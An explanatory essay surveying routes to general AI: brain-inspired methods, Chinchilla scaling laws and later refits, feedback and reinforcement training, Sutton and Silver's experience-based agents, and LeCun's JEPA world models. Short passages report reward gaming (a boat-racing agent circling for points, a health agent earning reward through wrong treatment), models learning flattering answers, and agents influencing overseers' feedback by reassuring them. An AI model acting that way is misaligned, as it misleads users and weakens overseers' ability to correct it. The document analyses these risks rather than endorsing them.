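Demis Hassabis made a more modest case at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and again in a 2017 article with three colleagues. He used the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a brain solves, the algorithm it uses and the biological hardware that runs the algorithm. Emulation copies the hardware, but Hassabis thought AI researchers should concentrate on the problem and the algorithm. These are the focus of *systems neuroscience*, the study of how circuits and regions work together. Studying the brain could suggest new algorithms or show that an existing one was worth pursuing, as when neuroscientists found that dopamine signals resemble a quantity in a standard learning algorithm.

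One of his favourite examples is memory replay. After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire again in the same order while the rat rests. DeepMind's Atari program similarly stored its experiences of the game and trained on a random sample of them, as well as on new ones. This helped because successive moments in a game are nearly identical and the program could learn several times from a rare success.

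The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. Neuroscience was probably more useful as encouragement for the technique than as its original source.

Neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, so copying the brain deserves some credit for every later success of deep learning. But most researchers doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in its standard form, and engineers working on machine translation developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures "fundamentally different" from brains, despite the shared terminology.

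## Scaling up neural networks trained on human data

Developers have improved today's leading AI systems mainly by scaling them up rather than by studying the brain. Supporters of this path argue that it has worked for years and does not require anyone to understand intelligence first.

### The Bitter Lesson

The scaling camp's favourite text is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a typical project the available computing power hardly changes, so researchers improve their program by adding what they know about the subject. A few years later they have vastly more computing power, and the built-in knowledge often makes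 it harder to use. Sutton gives four main examples:

- **Chess.** Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** In the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later took this trend further.
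- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks learn their own features from very few built-in assumptions.

Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use almost unlimited computation. He wants researchers to give AI systems ways to make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

The history supports Sutton, but more computation explains only part of the progress. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. A program also needs ways to ignore most of the possibilities, such as an estimate of how good a position is. Deep Blue's team tuned its estimates with a grandmaster's help, while later Go programs learned theirs. Sutton's examples are therefore better evidence for learning such shortcuts than for doing without them.

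Sutton's essay does not discuss large language models, and he rejects them as a route to AGI. Their developers still had good reason to like the essay, because they use a general learning method and build almost no knowledge of grammar or facts into the network.

### Why predicting text might be enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding the reality that produced the words. He gives the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the plot, the clues and the characters' motives.

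Arithmetic is a simpler example. There are about 8 billion ways to multiply one five-digit number by another, and no collection of text contains all the answers. A network that learned to multiply would therefore predict text containing such calculations better than one that memorised examples. Training rewards any change that improves prediction, so it should favour real understanding wherever memory and superficial patterns are not enough.

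This argument is plausible, but it describes what very good prediction would require, and an actual model may find a shortcut that works nearly as well, such as guessing the murderer from the habits of crime writers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* accepts that today's models must have built complex representations of language to predict as well as they do. One of the main disputes between supporters and critics of scaling is whether those representations amount to an understanding of the world.

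### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei showed that a language model's loss falls predictably as its size, training data and computation grow. This relationship, called a *scaling law*, makes scaling less of a gamble because researchers can estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

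loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Their earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same amount of computation for a network four times as large and much less text. The formula gives these values:

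| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any extra computation to make models larger. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The rule of thumb became 20 training tokens per parameter.

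The last row of the table shows how quickly returns diminish. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text needs a hundred times the computation. That increase halves the avoidable loss (the part above 1.69), from about 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18%.

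### What later refits changed

The formula's constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding: the paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, when the fitted value was 0.2849. The other was a software setting that had stopped the fitting procedure too early. Their own fit is:

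loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43 / *D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

The new fit gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and about 1.89 for a model with ten times the parameters and data. Its unavoidable loss is higher than in the original formula, which leaves less room for improvement, but the avoidable part falls faster. The new fit also implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which matches the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and found by two other methods. Their original formula contradicted those results by implying about 70.

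The practical advice has therefore held up better than the formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the listed sizes of the original models differed by up to 15.2% from a standard calculation, but correcting them left the ratio near 20. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a bias in the most widely used fitting method. When applied to the data for Meta's large Llama 3 model, the method overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%. This would waste only 6.5% of the computation, worth about $1.4 million, because moderate departures from the best ratio reduce efficiency only slightly.

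Researchers also better understand why the 2020 and 2022 teams disagreed. The teams counted parameters differently and chose different training settings, such as how quickly the step size changes, and these choices matter most in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could not see a scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size. With 256 combinations, they obtained an accurate one.

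Most developers now deliberately depart from the 20-to-1 ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model trained on far more text than the ratio calls for is cheaper to use. The savings matter a great deal if millions of people will use the model. But developers still often train their very largest models close to the ratio.

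### Why lower loss does not reveal which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an important ability may hardly affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and the model's probability for these answers rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0002. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

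Gradual improvement can also look sudden. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 3% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. If a test counts only complete solutions, scores will stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models *emergent*. Genewein and colleagues say that at least some of these jumps may result from the way researchers score the tests. Knowing this does not help much with forecasting, because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, the smaller models all perform about the same, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

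Emergence is one of several irregular patterns in how performance changes with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and fell, or got worse as the loss improved. The same task could follow different patterns in two studies that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The models were small by current standards, so the 39% may not apply to the largest ones, but developers have to extrapolate from small models.

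Loss is more useful for comparing models that already exist. The 2026 study of small models relies on an earlier finding that models with the same training data and loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. So a developer can be fairly confident that a lower loss means a better model overall, but still not know whether the next model can do a particular job.

### What developers have added since

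Chinchilla's formula covers only pretraining. Developers have since added more training stages and new ways to use the finished model, and these now account for much of its usefulness.

*Training on feedback* came first. A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind, so developers first train it on sample conversations. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually:

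1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the new model might otherwise produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But people sometimes prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one, and the model learns to give such answers.

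*Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* avoids this problem because software tests the answers. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. In a common version of the method, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes each correct attempt more likely in proportion to how far it scored above the average (0.75), and each wrong one less likely in proportion to how far it scored below (0.25). If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be hard but not too hard. According to Genewein and colleagues, training on such tasks and on carefully selected data has begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. However, most valuable work can't be checked automatically, and nobody knows how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to the rest.

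*Longer reasoning at the time of use* helps because a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. Writing out intermediate steps therefore allows more computation than answering immediately, and the model can build on its earlier results. Developers can also run the model several times. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 20 attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 88% of the time. Both methods give developers a reason to limit model size, because a very large model is expensive to run for thousands of tokens.

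*Tools and agents* extend what a model can do beyond producing text. Ordinary software carries out the model's request, such as a web search, and adds the result to the model's input. An *agent* repeats this cycle until it signals that the task is complete. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that was rewritten in another programming language with AI assistance in less than two weeks. Long tasks are still difficult because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, so it has to detect and correct its mistakes.

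Training on checkable tasks and reasoning for longer both fit the Bitter Lesson well, because they use learning and search, which improve with more computation. Human feedback fits it less well, because people's time doesn't get cheaper the way computing does.

### How fast computation is growing

Genewein and colleagues identify three trends that multiply one another:

- Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, as it has for six decades.
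- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the computation each year.

The first two together give 3.75, close to the observed growth in the largest training runs of about 4 times a year. The third makes the same hardware worth more, so researchers combine all three as *effective compute*:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

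Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year, which they call a conservative estimate, but all three factors are uncertain. Some recent work puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold.

The Chinchilla result is an example of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that replacing the 2020 advice with the 2022 advice had the same effect as multiplying computation by between 1.75 for small models and 4 for the largest. Developers could make that gain only once, so continued progress depends on a steady supply of new ideas. Genewein and colleagues say that most of the improvement has come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which makes the trend less fragile than it might seem.

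At a growth rate of ten times a year, the hundredfold increase in the worked example would take two years, and a 10-billionfold increase would take ten. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed task would also fall by a factor of at least four each year, even without further growth in spending. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. So scaling could change the economy considerably even if the best models stopped improving.

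### Data, power, money and diminishing returns

Critics doubt that these trends can continue for another decade. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. A model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, according to one of the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. That is nearly all of the world's usable public text, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens.

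Developers hope to make up the shortage with data from simulations, from agents' own experience and from the models themselves. Training models on their own unfiltered output tends to make them worse. A better method is to let a model reason for longer or try many times, keep only the best results, and train the next model on those. This works well when a program can identify the best results. In other fields it could be limited, as reinforcement learning is, by the lack of a practical and reliable way to judge the answers.

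Electricity is a second constraint. Developers are now planning data centres that need around a gigawatt each, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Chips also have to exchange data with memory and with thousands of other chips. As models grow, these transfers can take more time than the calculations, so doubling the number of chips may not double the speed.

The growth in spending looks hardest to sustain. A budget of $1 billion that grew 2.5 times a year would exceed $9 trillion after ten years. Investors would fund such growth only if AI brought in enormous revenue. If spending levelled off, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, if algorithms kept improving without ever-larger experiments.

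Diminishing returns are harder to assess than the other limits because the formula measures loss rather than the useful work customers pay for. Genewein and colleagues write that progress will be slow if each equal gain in ability requires a tenfold increase in effective compute, but that ability will grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute. They do not claim to know which is closer to the truth. Transformer reported little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, yet Yann LeCun says that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI. Sutskever, whose work did much to establish the case for scale, now calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

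## Learning by trial and error instead of from human text

Richard Sutton agrees with the developers of language models that general methods and more computation will beat hand-built knowledge, but he thinks they use the wrong data. In his view, an intelligent agent learns from what happens when it acts, whereas text only records what people have learned. His former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the board game Go, largely shares this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can make a machine about as competent as people at many tasks but probably cannot make it much better than them.

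Their alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. This is difficult because a reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it. A chess player, for example, may win because of a move made an hour earlier.

### The temporal-difference update

In the 1980s Sutton developed a way to deal with this delay, *temporal-difference learning*. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it can expect from each state s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

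new V(s) = V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and r is the reward received on the way there. The step size a controls how far the estimate moves. The discount factor g, usually a little below 1, makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. The agent has slightly more information at s′ than it had at s, so r + gV(s′) is usually a better estimate than V(s). The bracket is the difference between the two.

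Suppose a robot is in a corridor that it knows nothing about, so V(s) = 0. It moves into the kitchen, where it has often found its charger, so V(s′) = 1. The move itself brings no reward. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.9, the corridor's new value is:

0 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.09

If the kitchen's value stays at 1, a second trip raises the corridor's value to 0.171, and many trips bring it close to 0.9. Rooms that lead to the corridor also start to gain value, which spreads back from the charger one state at a time. The robot can use these values to choose where to go, as long as it sometimes tries other routes in case they are better.

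A game such as backgammon has too many positions to list, so a neural network has to estimate their values. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used such a network and reached master level in the early 1990s by playing against itself. Dopamine signals in the brain also resemble the bracketed error. Transformer points out that Sutton and Andrew Barto had described the algorithm years before anyone noticed this connection.

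### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, was much harder for computers than backgammon. DeepMind first trained a network for its AlphaGo program on 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, then improved it through games against itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program used both networks to decide which sequences of moves to search.

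In its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo made a move that, by its own network's estimate, a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started with only the rules and random play. Its network suggested moves and estimated the game's result, and a search used these guesses to find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

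| Program | Training data | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Human games, then self-play | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | Self-play only | The version that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play only | AlphaGo Master, a later version | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 (chess) | Self-play only | Stockfish, a leading chess program | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |

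DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human Go players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better within a day of training. Predicting experts' moves well is therefore a different skill from playing well, and Silver and Sutton's argument depends on that difference.

The results are weaker evidence that human data does harm. Huang and Lin, two investors in Silver's new company, say in their post *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that removing human data raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, reached about 4,860 with the same improved network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero, so most of the gain came from those improvements. Master was also far stronger than any human, so learning from human games first had not limited it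 to human level.

### From "Reward Is Enough" to OaK

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed that pursuing reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. In their example, a squirrel seeking food has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its food, plan for winter, and mislead other squirrels that might steal from it. On this view, a designer does not need separate theories of perception, memory or social skill, because an agent that maximises reward will acquire each of these abilities if it helps.

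*Reward Is Enough* does not claim that an agent starting from nothing would learn these abilities in a practical amount of time, so its hypothesis could be true and still be of little help to engineers. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI also pursues reward, but it has unlimited computation, and a real squirrel inherits much of its ability from millions of years of evolution.

The Alberta Plan, which Sutton published with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski in 2022, is a research programme for finding practical algorithms. Its twelve steps begin with simple predictions that the agent updates continually, then add values, control and planning. The agent never has a separate training period. Sutton thinks this is what learning normally means, and in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called the field "weird" for needing the phrase "continual learning".

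The plan's eleventh step is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a way of behaving that continues until some condition is met, such as walking until you reach a door. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the summary of a talk by Sutton, describes a system in which every part keeps learning and the agent creates its own abstractions in five stages. A household robot might go through them like this:

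1. **Feature.** From its camera images, the robot constructs a signal that is on when a door is open.
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of turning that signal on.
3. **Option.** By trial and error, it learns a sequence of movements that opens doors.
4. **Model.** It learns what usually follows, including how long the movements take and what reward they bring.
5. **Planning.** It can now plan a trip through the house in terms of opening doors instead of individual motor commands.

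OaK also gives every weight its own step size, which it learns. A weight that helps predict that dropped objects fall should hardly change, while one that helps predict where someone left their keys should change quickly. Most neural networks have no such direct way to protect old knowledge while they learn something new.

This is still a design, and it has not been shown to produce general intelligence. The blogger galtay, who attended the 2025 talk, felt that Sutton was explaining exciting ideas he had not completely worked out. Sutton named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck.

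### The era of experience

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton explain why language models overtook reinforcement learning. Programs like AlphaZero mastered closed problems with one precise reward but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. Human text covered a huge variety of tasks, so researchers largely moved to language models. Silver and Sutton think this shift gave up the ability to discover new knowledge, and they want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

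Their agents would differ from a standard chatbot in four ways:

- They would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They would act through software, sensors and machines as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions.
- They could develop ways of reasoning that do not imitate human thought.

The change in rewards matters most for Silver and Sutton's claim about a ceiling. Suppose an assistant proposes a cake recipe that looks strange but is delicious. The assistant cannot learn this from an expert who scores the recipe just by reading it, but it can learn it from people who bake the cake and say whether they enjoyed it. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward *grounded*. It can still come from a person, but that person judges the result instead of predicting it.

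They make a similar argument about reasoning. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond those ideas by testing them against the world. An agent that could not run its own tests would tend to repeat the assumptions of its time.

### Do language models have goals?

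Sutton objects to language models partly because he regards having a goal as central to intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting text does not count as a goal because it is not about changing the world. In pretraining, the next token is already in the text, so the model's predictions cannot change what comes next. An agent can pursue a goal because its actions do change what comes next.

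Sutton also objects that language models do not learn from consequences. When a deployed model gives someone advice, its weights stay the same whether or not the advice works. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. In Sequoia Capital's summary, he thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

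These positions are consistent with Sutton's Bitter Lesson. Text contains what people have already discovered, so Sutton can treat learning from it as another way of building in human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that learn from text, as chess programs trained by self-play overtook those that relied on human knowledge of the game.

The usual reply is that developers now also train language models with RL, so a model rewarded for writing a working program is learning from the results of its own actions. Patel argued after the interview that imitation and RL complement each other, because a model that has learned from people is a good starting point for trial and error.

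Starting from a pretrained model matters a great deal, because a network that chose tokens at random would almost never produce a correct proof and so would receive almost no reward to learn from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. A pretrained model produces sensible attempts from the beginning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning (RL) directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

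AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton use as their own leading example, also supports this reply. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with a pretrained language model and about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each one.

The charge that language models lack goals is therefore much weaker against models that have had this training. Sutton's point about consequences is stronger, because deployed models still normally stop learning when training ends. In the blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward*, Deniz adds that language is one of the main ways people learn from others. Silver and Sutton can accept this, since they count human interaction as part of an agent's experience, but it makes the contrast between experience and human data less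 sharp than their slogan suggests.

### Rewards, exploration and slow learning

Most human goals are harder to define than winning at Go. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players while crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

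Silver and Sutton suggest grounded rewards, such as scoring a health assistant on changes in resting heart rate, sleep and activity. But some heart drugs lower the resting heart rate even of people who do not need them, so the assistant could earn reward by recommending the wrong treatment.

Silver and Sutton's solution has two levels. The agent pursues measurable signals such as heart rate, while user feedback adjusts which signals count and by how much. This is better than a fixed reward because people who become worried about the agent's behaviour can change the reward before the damage becomes serious, but they have to notice the problem in time. The agent also has a reason to influence their feedback, for instance by reassuring them. Silver and Sutton say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and they accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own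 for long periods.

Exploration creates another danger, because an agent has to try some actions before it knows their effects. A program that loses a practice game does no harm, but random actions in a moving car could. Simple RL agents often explore by choosing a small share of their actions at random. A self-driving car that made ten decisions a second and chose 1% of them this way would do something random every ten seconds on average. Engineers can restrict the allowed actions or let the agent explore in a simulator first, but the restrictions may rule out useful discoveries, and the simulator may leave out an important real-world hazard.

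Learning outside a simulator is also slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, which would take a person playing five games a day almost 2,700 years. Nobody can speed up a drug trial or a growing season in the same way, and Silver and Sutton think this might naturally slow self-improving AI. Transformer compares Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation, with the article's author, who passed her driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. The comparison slightly understates how much experience people need, since a teenager already knows a lot about roads and moving objects. But Silver and Sutton's agents would have to learn that kind of prior knowledge too. One hope is that an agent could learn a model of the world and practise inside it.

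An AI practitioner quoted by Brown in *Screaming in a windowless van* goes further and says that deep RL has only worked in highly constrained environments. That claim is too strong given recent results with language models, which choose from an enormous number of possible answers. However, human text narrowed the search for those models, and software could often check their answers. There is much less evidence that deep RL works for agents without either advantage.

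### Two companies, two versions of the plan

Silver left DeepMind to test the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September the company had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II.

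The company plans to build a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to new science through its own experience. Huang and Lin say it will use no pretraining and no human data. This plan goes further than the 2025 essay, which treated AlphaProof's mix of human and self-generated proofs as a sign of progress. By September 2026 the company had announced money, staff and hardware, but no result comparable to AlphaProof's.

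Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* reports that both left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AGI company, because they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely. They want algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, unlike DeepMind's Atari program. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

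Other new companies are also interested in continual learning, but are not necessarily giving up human data. Fortune (2026) names Adaption Labs, which wants to build models that adapt efficiently to the task at hand, and Core Automation, whose founder Jerry Tworek helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models.

Silver and Sutton now seem to disagree about simulators. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", which suggests an artificial environment where experience is easy to get and mistakes are harmless. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their *big world hypothesis* is that reality is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. If they are right, an agent that had mastered Ineffable's artificial world would still have much to learn outside it, and could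 learn it only as fast as real events happen.

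## Learning a predictive model of the physical world

Trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous, so an agent benefits from predicting what an action will do before taking it. A *world model* is an internal model that makes such predictions. Yann LeCun thinks that a machine should learn one mainly by watching the world, as animals do, and that this matters more for general intelligence than learning from text.

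### LeCun's case

A cat can judge a jump without knowing any words. Babies learn in their first year that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported objects fall. LeCun infers that common sense comes mostly from observation and that language builds on it later.

He also estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text that trains a large language model. The estimate assumes about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry 2 megabytes a second. The comparison overstates the importance of vision, because much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also acquire common sense. But they too learn a great deal from touch, sound and movement before they can talk.

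The other half of the argument concerns action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer can infer that a pool lies below the frame, expect a splash, and see that the same dive would be a disaster if the pool were empty. Oh adds that a world model separates knowledge of how things behave from any particular goal. A robot that knows what happens when it pushes a cup can use that knowledge to set a table or clear one, whereas simpler reinforcement learning would have to learn each task from its own rewards.

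### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

The obvious way to learn from video is to predict the next frame, pixel by pixel. LeCun considers this wasteful. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper he co-wrote at Meta, point out that such a model has to predict the position of every blade of grass in a field, although an agent rarely needs to know it. The alternative he proposed in 2022 is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose the training video shows a ball that rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side:

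1. **Encode the observed part.** A neural network *f*, the encoder, turns the frames before the ball disappears (*x*) into a list of numbers, *s* = *f*(*x*). This list is the *encoding*, or embedding.
2. **Encode the target.** An encoder also turns the frames in which the ball reappears (*y*) into an encoding, *t* = *f*(*y*).
3. **Predict the second encoding from the first.** Another network *g*, the predictor, receives *s* and some information *c* about what to predict, such as how far ahead to look or what action the agent takes. It outputs a guess, *p* = *g*(*s*, *c*).
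4. **Measure the error between encodings.** The loss is the distance between *p* and *t*. If *t* is (0.8, −0.3) and *p* is (0.6, 0.1), the differences are 0.2 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.6. Real encodings contain far more numbers.

Training adjusts the networks to reduce this loss. Because training doesn't involve reconstructing the frames, the encoder can ignore the carpet's pattern and keep the ball's position and speed.

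However, the encoder tends to discard whatever the predictor cannot predict, as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains. Some of this information is important, such as which way a pedestrian will turn. A predictor that gives several possible futures could help, but according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have studied one such version of JEPA only in theory and on toy problems.

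### The collapse problem

The easiest way to reach zero loss in this training is to give every video the same encoding, which teaches the model nothing. If the encoder outputs (0, 0) every time, the predictor can always output (0, 0) and be correct. Researchers call this *collapse*. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial form, in which the encodings vary in only a few directions and most of their capacity goes unused. Models that reconstruct the original image avoid collapse because they could not reconstruct different images from the same encoding.

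Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Pushing different inputs apart.** Training penalises similar encodings of unrelated images. This gets expensive because a batch of 1,000 images contains almost 500,000 pairs.
- **A slow copy.** A second encoder produces the targets. Its weights are a running average of the main encoder's, and training never adjusts them directly. V-JEPA 2 uses this method, which works well in practice but has little theory behind it.
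- **A frozen encoder.** Researchers train the encoder by some other method first and then stop changing it. It cannot collapse, but the predictor can only use the information that this encoder happens to keep.
- **Extra loss terms.** These keep the numbers in the encoding varied and stop them from duplicating one another. PLDM, one such system, has seven terms in its loss, which makes it unstable and hard to tune.

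Balestriero and LeCun wanted a single remedy with a theoretical justification. They argue that when an encoder's future tasks are unknown, its encodings should form a Gaussian cloud, bell-shaped and equally wide in every direction. Checking this directly is hard when an encoding has hundreds of numbers, so their method, SIGReg, projects the cloud onto many random lines and compares each projection with a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if the projections match along every line, the whole cloud matches. A collapsed encoder produces a spike on every line, which SIGReg penalizes heavily.

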